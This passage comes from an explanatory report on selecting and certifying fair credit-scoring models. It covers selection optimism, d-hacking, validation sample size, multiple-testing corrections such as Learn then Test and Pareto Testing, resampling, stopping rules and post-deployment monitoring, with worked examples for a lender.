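| Adult | Random forest, new seeds | −0.006 | +0.013 | 30 percent |
| Adult | Random forest, resampling | −0.010 | +0.012 | 37 percent |
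| German Credit | Decision tree, resampling | −0.002 | −0.001 | 1.1 percent |
| German Credit | Logistic regression, resampling | −0.014 | −0.006 | 1.8 percent |
| German Credit | Random forest, new seeds | +0.002 | −0.003 | 0.4 percent |
| German Credit | Random forest, resampling | −0.006 | +0.003 | 1.3 percent |

All four reductions in the gap on Adult were statistically significant, but none of the changes on German Credit were. A random choice from 100 models would find the best one 1 percent of the time, so the evaluation scores on German Credit were almost useless for finding it. The paper attributes the lack of improvement on German Credit to the small dataset and the very small initial gap. Both reduce the real share in the formula above, because a small sample increases the error and a small initial gap leaves little real disparity to remove.

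The reductions on Adult sometimes came with a loss of utility. For logistic regression, this loss was larger than the gain in fairness, if one counts both in the same units, because the search ignored utility. The 2,000 repeats used for the significance tests appear to redraw models while keeping the same people in the evaluation and test sets, so they don't show how the results would change with other people.

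Even on Adult, the search often rejected a model that turned out to have a smaller gap than the one it chose, and this happened more often as the number of models grew. The paper therefore advises against punishing firms merely for rejecting such a model, since this can happen in an honest search. A court that treats a rejected model as evidence against a firm should ask how the model scored when the firm rejected it.

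*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* followed in 2025 with about 4 million retrained models. It treated each full dataset as the whole population, so every model's true gap was known, and gave the developer a sample of only 3,000 people. The true gap often varied by about 20 percent across retrained models, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5 percent, which supports the view that retraining can find real improvements. After about 60 models, however, the average gain from training one more fell to hundredths of a percent. Optimism keeps growing beyond that point, and in the lender's example with independent errors, it would rise from 0.026 with 60 candidates to 0.036 with 1,000.

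The paper's stopping rule accounts for selection optimism only by assuming that it doesn't shrink as the search goes on. (The printed inequality is reversed, but the argument needs this direction.) The true gain from another model is then no larger than the apparent gain, so the developer can safely stop when the apparent gain is too small to justify continuing. The rule doesn't estimate how much the chosen model's score overstates its performance, and the paper warns that with little data the model could do much worse on new people.

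The 2025 study and the earlier experiment both measure gaps in selection rates, but the 2025 study does not replicate the earlier one. None of the works consulted chose models by their estimated average causal effect (ACE) and then checked the choice on new data. If the attribute has no confounders, the two studies' results apply to the ACE on yes-or-no decisions. With confounders, searching for a model by its ACE would probably be less reliable, because the weights and nuisance models add error.

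### D-hacking

Firms can also exploit selection optimism to mislead. In *D-Hacking*, Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) use "d-hacking" to mean choosing a model because it looks fair in one sample, when its fairness may not carry over to others. The name comes from p-hacking, which means analyzing data in different ways until a result is statistically significant. D-hacking can be deliberate or accidental.

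Black and colleagues trained four types of model to reduce the gap in selection rates between men and women. They did this on ten random splits of two datasets, one of Boston mortgage applications and one of German credit records. Logistic regression had the largest average gap on both datasets. For each dataset, they then picked the split on which logistic regression had its smallest gap.

| Dataset | Model | Average gap over ten splits | Gap on the chosen split |
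|---|---|---|---|
| Boston mortgages | Decision tree | 10.6 percent | 12.8 percent |
| Boston mortgages | Logistic regression | 20.1 percent | 6.7 percent |
| Boston mortgages | Random forest | 9.5 percent | 10.9 percent |
| Boston mortgages | Support vector machine | 9.0 percent | 8.4 percent |
| German Credit | Decision tree | 8.9 percent | 6.3 percent |
| German Credit | Logistic regression | 9.2 percent | 0.8 percent |
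| German Credit | Random forest | 8.6 percent | 3.6 percent |
| German Credit | Support vector machine | 8.1 percent | 5.0 percent |

On the chosen split, logistic regression looks like the fairest model in both datasets, but on average it appears to be the least fair. The evidence for this is stronger in the mortgage data, where its average gap was about twice as large as the others'. On German Credit, the four averages are so close that it's doubtful whether logistic regression was really the least fair. Each German Credit test set had only 200 people. With two equal groups and an approval rate of 70 percent, the standard error of the gap would be 6.5 percentage points, and a model with no true gap would show an absolute gap of about 5 points on average.

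The experiment shows that a misleading split can exist, but it doesn't measure how often a team would come across one by accident. A firm that wants to mislead, however, can try as many splits as it likes. More complex models also had misleading splits. On the mortgage data, the neural network with the largest average gap, 10.8 percent, had a gap of 0.7 percent on its best split.

Plaintiffs can also overfit by choosing a model after seeing the data used to judge it. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* describes a firm that finds two models equally good during development and deploys one of them arbitrarily. The other model may perform better on later data, and a plaintiff who has seen those data can present it as the alternative the firm should have chosen. The later data can still help the firm decide which model to use from then on, but they don't show that its original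 choice was a mistake.

Black and colleagues also tested models on a different population, where a fair score can mislead even if it was not due to luck. They trained models on data from California and applied them in Tennessee. The support vector machine had the smallest gap in California, 3.3 percent, but its gap in Tennessee was 11.5 percent, compared with 9.7 percent for logistic regression. A larger validation set from California would not have corrected this. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) reports a similar limitation for image models. A selection rule that favored small gaps between groups worked on several datasets, but its success depended on the validation data resembling the test data.

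### The size of the validation set

Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2021) tested in *OmniFair* how the size of the validation set affects a fairness limit. Their system gives each training example a weight that depends on λ, then searches for the λ that gives the most accurate model within the limit. Using 11,001 records from the COMPAS data, they limited the gap in selection rates between racial groups to 0.03 on the validation set.

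One experiment kept the training and test sets the same and used parts of different sizes from a validation set that held 20 percent of the data. The gap on the test set was above 0.03 with too few validation records and settled close to 0.03 as the number grew.

Sampling error explains the first result. If half of each group receives a positive prediction, the estimated difference between the groups' positive prediction rates has a standard error of 0.071 with 100 people per group, more than twice the limit of 0.03. With 1,000 people per group, the standard error is still 0.022. A search over many values of λ will easily find one that meets the limit by chance.

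The system chooses the most accurate model whose gap on the validation set is within the limit of 0.03. Because accuracy usually falls as the gap shrinks, that model tends to be only just within the limit, and its gap on new data could easily be above or below 0.03. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a model may break the limit on other test sets, and leave guarantees for unseen data to future work. More validation data brings the true gap closer to the limit, but a lender that needs the true gap to be below 0.03 has to set a lower limit when choosing the model.

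## Checking and reporting the chosen model

The chosen model's validation scores make it look better than it is, so the lender needs to score it again on people whose data was not used in training or selection. Before doing so, the lender should decide which results would stop it from deploying the model.

### A plan written in advance

The whole procedure has six steps:

1. Write down the causal graph, the effect to score, and the estimator with its settings, such as the limits on propensity scores.
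2. Write down the selection rule, the limits and the list of candidates.
3. Train the candidates and the nuisance models on the training data.
4. Apply the rule to the validation data and pick a model.
5. Score that model once on the test data.
6. Deploy it if it meets the limits. If it doesn't, follow a fallback plan written before step 5.

The lender can return from step 4 to step 3 and train more candidates, but this increases selection optimism. It can't return from step 5, because the test set would then become a second validation set. Luo and colleagues took a similar precaution by creating additional datasets for tuning settings such as step sizes, because reusing one dataset would mean evaluating the fairness gap on it many times.

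The fallback plan matters because a team whose model has failed will want to try the next one on the same test data. Suppose five models all have a true ACE at the limit, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of passing. If the lender tries them in turn until one passes, it has a 23 percent chance of approving one. Models scored on the same applicants have correlated errors, so the actual chance would be lower, but still above 5 percent.

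The lender could instead keep its present process or collect new test data. It could also test several models in a fixed order and stop at the first failure. For example, it could test the strictest candidate, F, first and test E only if F passes. The lender would approve a model that exceeds the limit only if the first such model in the order passed its test, and the chance of that is at most 5 percent. The lender deploys E if both pass, F if only F passes, and neither if F fails.

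### Presuming that the model is unfair

The tests in the section on selection rules let a model through unless the data showed it to be unfair, so a small sample helped it pass. The lender can reverse the burden of proof by presuming that the ACE exceeds the limit and accepting the model only if the data disprove this. With a limit of 0.05 and a 5 percent error rate, a model passes if

U + 1.645 × standard error ≤ 0.05

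where U is again the absolute value of the estimated ACE. E has an estimate of 0.020 and a standard error of 0.011 (0.0112 before rounding), so its upper bound is 0.038 and it passes.

That calculation is valid for one model the lender picked without looking at these data. If the lender tests all six candidates on the validation set, each one that exceeds the limit has its own chance of passing by luck. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent error rate by the number of tests. The chance of at least one false pass is then at most 5 percent, because it can't exceed the sum of the separate chances.

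| Models tested | Error rate per test | Multiplier | Upper bound for E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 percent | 1.645 | 0.038 |
| 6 | 0.83 percent | 2.39 | 0.047 |
| 100 | 0.05 percent | 3.29 | 0.057 |

E passes among six candidates but not among 100, although its score is the same. C fails in every row because its estimate is already at the limit.

A model is now less likely to pass when the sample is small. With six candidates and unchanged estimates, F needs about 350 people in each group to pass, and E needs about 800.

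The correction is too strict for candidates with similar errors. If every pair of estimates had a correlation of 0.98, as C and D do, the correct multiplier would be about 1.8 for six candidates and 2.0 for 100. Among 100 candidates, E would then pass with an upper bound of 0.042. Models as different as A and F probably have less similar errors. The lender can estimate the multiplier by resampling applicants and recording the largest standardized error among the candidates each time.

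### Learn then Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, turned this approach into a general method for choosing a model's settings. For each setting, they assume that its risk, usually an average loss, exceeds a limit. They then compute a p-value, which bounds the chance of a result this favorable if the assumption were true. They certify the settings whose p-values pass a correction that keeps the chance of wrongly certifying any setting below a chosen level. Sometimes no setting passes.

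The guarantee covers every setting in the set at once, so the user can choose freely among them, even by another score computed on the same data. The lender can therefore certify candidates by their ACE and then deploy the certified one with the lowest validation loss, without correcting again for that second choice.

The lender can test its penalized candidates in the fixed order described above, from the largest λ to the smallest, instead of using a Bonferroni correction. Each test then gets the full 5 percent error rate. F's upper bound is 0.023 and E's is 0.038, so both pass. C's is 0.068, so the lender stops there and picks E. The same order would work with 100 values of λ, and E's bound would still be 0.038, provided every stricter model passed. Models that differ only in their random seeds have no natural order, so the lender needs to either use Bonferroni or rank them on a separate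 dataset.

In one experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues set limits on two kinds of error in image recognition and allowed a 10 percent chance of breaking either limit. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, a more flexible version of the fixed order broke a limit about 10 percent of the time, so it used the whole allowance without exceeding it.

*Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) describes later versions for quantiles of the loss, for several limits at once and for data that arrive over time. Some control the expected share of bad settings in the certified set, not the chance that it contains any. This guarantee is too weak for a lender, which deploys only one model and could pick a bad one.

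### What these guarantees require for the ACE

The method needs a valid p-value for the ACE. Angelopoulos and colleagues obtain p-values that hold at any sample size for average losses between 0 and 1. The ACE is a difference between two averages. Because the limit applies in both directions, the lender should test separately whether the ACE is below +0.05 and above −0.05, and accept a model only if it passes both tests. The two tests need no further correction, since a model that exceeds the limit in one direction has at most a 5 percent chance of passing the test for that direction.

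Without confounding, Hoeffding's inequality gives a guarantee that holds at any sample size and assumes only that predictions lie between 0 and 1, but it adds 0.055 to each estimate instead of 0.018. No candidate would pass with that margin, and E would need about 3,300 people in each group to pass. With confounders, the lender has to rely on the normal approximation for the doubly robust estimator. The 5 percent error rate is then approximate, and it holds only if the causal graph is right and the nuisance models are good enough.

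Angelopoulos and colleagues also warn that their guarantees apply to the average over everyone, so all the errors could fall on one race or sex. The lender can set additional limits for subgroups and require a model to pass every test, which again needs no further correction. The normal approximation becomes unreliable in very small subgroups. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) combines Bayesian modeling with bounds that hold in small samples, but it covers group fairness measures, not causal effects.

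### Pareto Testing

When the candidates have no natural order, the lender can learn one from part of the data. In *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022) split the selection data into two parts. They use the first part to find the Pareto frontier and rank its models by how likely they are to meet the limits. They then test the models in that order on the second part until one fails, and choose the model with the best remaining score from those that passed.

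They tested the method on five text classification tasks, not on fairness. A language model had 6,480 possible settings for skipping parts of its computation, and they aimed to save as much computation as possible while limiting the loss of accuracy. They report how often the limit was broken for one task. On that task, choosing the setting that appeared to meet the limit with the least computation broke it more than the permitted 10 percent of the time, while Pareto Testing stayed within 10 percent. Pareto Testing also saved more computation on all five tasks than the other methods with a guarantee. *Uncertainty Quantification and Risk Control for Multiple Sound Source Localization* (2026) applies the same steps to locating sounds.

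If the lender splits its 2,000 validation applicants in half, the standard error rises to 0.016 and Pareto Testing adds 0.026 to each estimate. Bonferroni uses all the data and adds 0.027 with six candidates, so splitting gains almost nothing. With 100 candidates, Bonferroni adds 0.037, while Pareto Testing still adds 0.026. Pareto Testing is therefore most useful after a large search over seeds and settings. The lender can test a single series of penalties in order of λ without splitting the data.

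### Repeating the whole selection

A test set shows how one model performs, but not whether the procedure would choose a similar model again or how good its choices usually are.

Nested cross-validation measures how good the procedure's choices are. The lender divides its data into, say, five outer folds and sets one aside. On the other four, it runs the entire procedure, which includes training the candidates, fitting the nuisance models and choosing a candidate on an inner validation set. It then scores the chosen candidate on the fold it set aside, and repeats this for each fold. The difference between the chosen candidates' inner and outer scores estimates the selection optimism. With five outer folds, six candidates and one inner split, this takes 30 training runs.

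The five selected models may differ, so the result applies to the procedure and not to the model the lender will deploy. Small folds also inflate absolute effects, so the lender should apply the earlier noise correction to each fold's squared effect before averaging across folds.

Bootstrapping shows how stable the choice is. The lender draws 2,000 applicants at random, with replacement, from its validation set, recomputes every candidate's scores and applies the rule. It repeats this perhaps 1,000 times and counts how often the rule chooses each candidate. If the candidates' errors are highly correlated and the order of their losses doesn't change, the lender can calculate the expected results for two rules from the estimates and the standard error.

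| Rule, with a limit of 0.05 | C wins | E wins | F wins | No model passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss with estimated ACE within the limit | 50 percent | 50 percent | under 1 percent | under 1 percent |
| Lowest loss among models certified in fixed order | 5 percent | 80 percent | 14 percent | 1 percent |

The simple limit picks C on the real data, but that choice is no more stable than a coin toss. These percentages are not the chances that each model is the best. A near tie means the data can't separate two candidates, so the lender may as well choose on other grounds, such as maintenance cost.

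Resampling only the validation set leaves out the variation from training. Panero and colleagues use a nested bootstrap that includes it:

1. Draw a bootstrap sample of all the data and split it into training and validation sets.
2. Draw a further bootstrap sample from the training set, fit a model with the required level of fairness, and score its fairness and accuracy on the validation set.
3. Repeat step 2 many times for each split, and repeat step 1 for many splits.

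The result is a joint distribution of fairness and accuracy. In their linear regression simulations, 100 outer and 20 inner samples meant fitting 2,000 models for each dataset. The first step draws people with replacement and then splits them, so copies of one person can end up in both the training and validation sets. With an 80/20 split, about 55 percent of validation records would have a copy in the training set, so the lender should keep all copies of a person in the same set.

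Panero and colleagues measured how much of a model's predictive signal came from race, sex and age, using data on the grades of 20,800 law students and on reoffending among 5,855 defendants in the COMPAS data. Models trained to meet an unfairness target had a spread of unfairness centered close to the target, with part of the spread above it. On the law school data, the spread was narrow enough to tell apart models with neighboring targets, but on COMPAS even the spreads for targets of 0.2 and 0.5 overlapped. They conclude that a team has to aim below its threshold, by an amount that depends on the data. If the lender's resampled ACEs have a standard deviation of 0.011, it should aim for an ACE of about 0.032 to have a 95 percent chance of staying within 0.05.

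To choose from the joint distribution, Panero and colleagues suggest an asymmetric score such as the pinball loss, which penalizes a model more for exceeding the limit than for falling short of it:

Penalty = τ × (ACE − limit) above the limit

Penalty = (1 − τ) × (limit − ACE) below the limit

At τ = 0.9, an excess is penalized nine times as heavily as an equal shortfall. Averaged over the resamples, C's penalty is about 0.0045 and E's is 0.0030, so E is better. At τ = 0.8, E's penalty doubles to 0.0060 and C is better. The lender therefore has to justify τ just as it would a selection weight. Panero and colleagues leave causal measures to future work, although the resampling would work with any estimate of the ACE.

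### Showing that the search was long enough

A critic may accept that the chosen model meets the limit but argue that the lender should have kept looking. The stopping rule in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* addresses this for models retrained at random. Let u be the smallest gap in selection rates found so far, t the number of models trained and δ the permitted chance of error. Then

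Expected gain from one more model ≤ u × [1 − ((t − 1)/δ + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))]

The part in square brackets bounds the chance that the next model has a smaller gap. The gap can't fall below zero, so u is the most the next model could reduce it. The developer stops when the full bound falls below the cost of training one more model, divided by the value of reducing the gap by one unit. With probability 1 − δ, the bound on the chance holds at every t, so the developer can check it after each model. The table uses δ = 0.05 and a smallest gap of 0.10.

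| Models trained | Bound on the chance of improvement | Average chance of improvement | Bound on the expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 27 percent | 4.8 percent | 0.027 |
| 100 | 7.4 percent | 1.0 percent | 0.0074 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 percent | 0.1 percent | 0.0010 |

The bound is several times the average chance because it has to hold even after an unlucky start. In experiments on income, employment and mortgage data, a developer following the rule would generally have trained tens more models than one with full information. The excess was larger for logistic regression and on the mortgage data. The extra models add little expense when training is cheap, and the paper reports a cost of about $0.00004 per model. According to the paper, larger industry datasets would make each model more expensive and probably reduce the variation between models.

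The rule extends to other measures whose average lies between 0 and 1, including a weighted sum of disparity and error. The absolute ACE also lies in that range, but the paper doesn't test the rule on it. The rule's assumption about selection optimism would also have to hold for the ACE estimates. A lender still needs the test set to show that its model is fair.

### Testing whether a better model exists

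It is harder to determine whether any model, including ones the lender never trained, would be both more accurate and fairer. Liu and Molinari (2024) developed a statistical test for this in *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*. They measure accuracy by each group's average loss and unfairness by the difference between those two losses.

Their method plots every achievable pair of group losses. These pairs form a convex set, and so do the pairs that would improve on the existing model. If the model is on the frontier, a straight line can separate the two sets. If no line can, some alternative is at least as accurate for both groups, at least as fair, and better on at least one of these measures. The test uses the data to estimate how far the two sets are from being separable by a line. A related test checks whether banning group membership as an input makes the whole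 frontier worse, which is relevant to candidates such as D.

The test presumes that the existing model is on the frontier, so a small sample favors the firm.

Lenders also have missing outcomes, because they see repayment only for the applicants they approved. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, allow for this and for separate measures of accuracy and fairness. For classification error and the gap in selection rates, they need no assumption about why outcomes are missing. They fill in each missing outcome so that the existing model's decision is correct, assuming repayment if the model would approve the person and default if it would reject them. This is the hardest case for an alternative model, so one that still reduces the error in both groups without widening the gap would do so whatever the missing outcomes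 were.

This result requires some observed repayments and some observed defaults for every kind of applicant, so it does not apply to a lender that never lends to certain profiles. If outcomes are missing at random given the recorded inputs, the method works with any loss on yes-or-no decisions. The October 2026 draft has no empirical application yet.

Neither paper covers the lender's exact pair of scores, because both use losses on decisions and cross-entropy is a loss on probabilities. The second paper's results do apply to the ACE on decisions if the attribute has no confounders.

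### A report for the lender's model

The next table is a short report for the running example, with invented test results. The lender selected the model by loss and ACE alone, but would deploy it only if the effect in each age group stayed within a set limit.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Effect scored | Total effect of group membership on the predicted probability of repayment |
| Causal assumptions | Age is the only confounder; income and education are mediators |
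| Estimator | Doubly robust; nuisance models fitted on training data; propensity scores kept between 0.02 and 0.98 |
| Data | 2,000 validation and 2,000 test applicants, with no one in both |
| Models trained | Six, A to F |
| Selection rule | Test penalized models from strongest to weakest against an ACE limit of 0.05 and stop at the first failure; take the lowest loss among those that pass |
| Validation result | E: loss 0.515 nats, ACE +0.020, upper bound 0.038 |
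| Stability | E won 80 percent of resamples, F 14 percent, C 5 percent |
| Conditions for deployment | ACE and the effect in each age group within 0.05 at a 5 percent error rate; F tested before E |
| Test result for F | Loss 0.562; ACE +0.007, upper bound 0.025; effect +0.010 at age 40 or over and +0.003 under 40; passes |
| Test result for E | Loss 0.518; ACE +0.024, upper bound 0.042; effect +0.088 at age 40 or over and −0.072 under 40; fails |
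| Hidden confounding | A factor 25 points more common in group 1 that raises F's predictions by 0.10 would bring its upper bound to the limit |
| Decision | Deploy F; name of the person responsible and date |

E meets the limit on the ACE, but only because large effects in the two age groups cancel out. Deploying F instead adds 0.044 nats of loss. If the lender had included the age groups in its selection rule, it would have rejected E on the validation data. It could then have trained new candidates with a penalty on each age group's effect, and perhaps found a better model than F before using the test data.

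### After deployment

The test result holds only while applicants resemble those in the test set and the lender uses the model in the same way. The lender should therefore keep track of:

- the ACE and the age-group effects, which it can estimate for all applicants as soon as they apply
- the loss, once loans have had time to default
- the mix of applicants, including the size of each group and the overlap in confounders
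- approval rates and the effect on decisions, especially after a change in the cut-off

Frequent checks raise the chance of a false alarm. If the model's ACE stays exactly at the limit, twelve independent monthly tests at the 5 percent level have a 46 percent chance of at least one alarm. The lender can divide the error rate by twelve or use the sequential tests that Farzaneh and Simeone describe, which remain valid however often the lender checks. Monthly samples may also be too small. With 100 new applicants per group each month and the error rate divided by twelve, an alarm would require an estimated ACE of about 0.14. A rolling twelve-month estimate, with a standard error of about 0.010, would reveal much smaller changes.

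The lender should log its predictions, inputs and model versions so that it can repeat these calculations. Liu and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act requires technical documentation, logging and appropriate accuracy for high-risk AI systems throughout their life. If the lender retrains the model or changes its inputs, the result is a new candidate that needs new test data.
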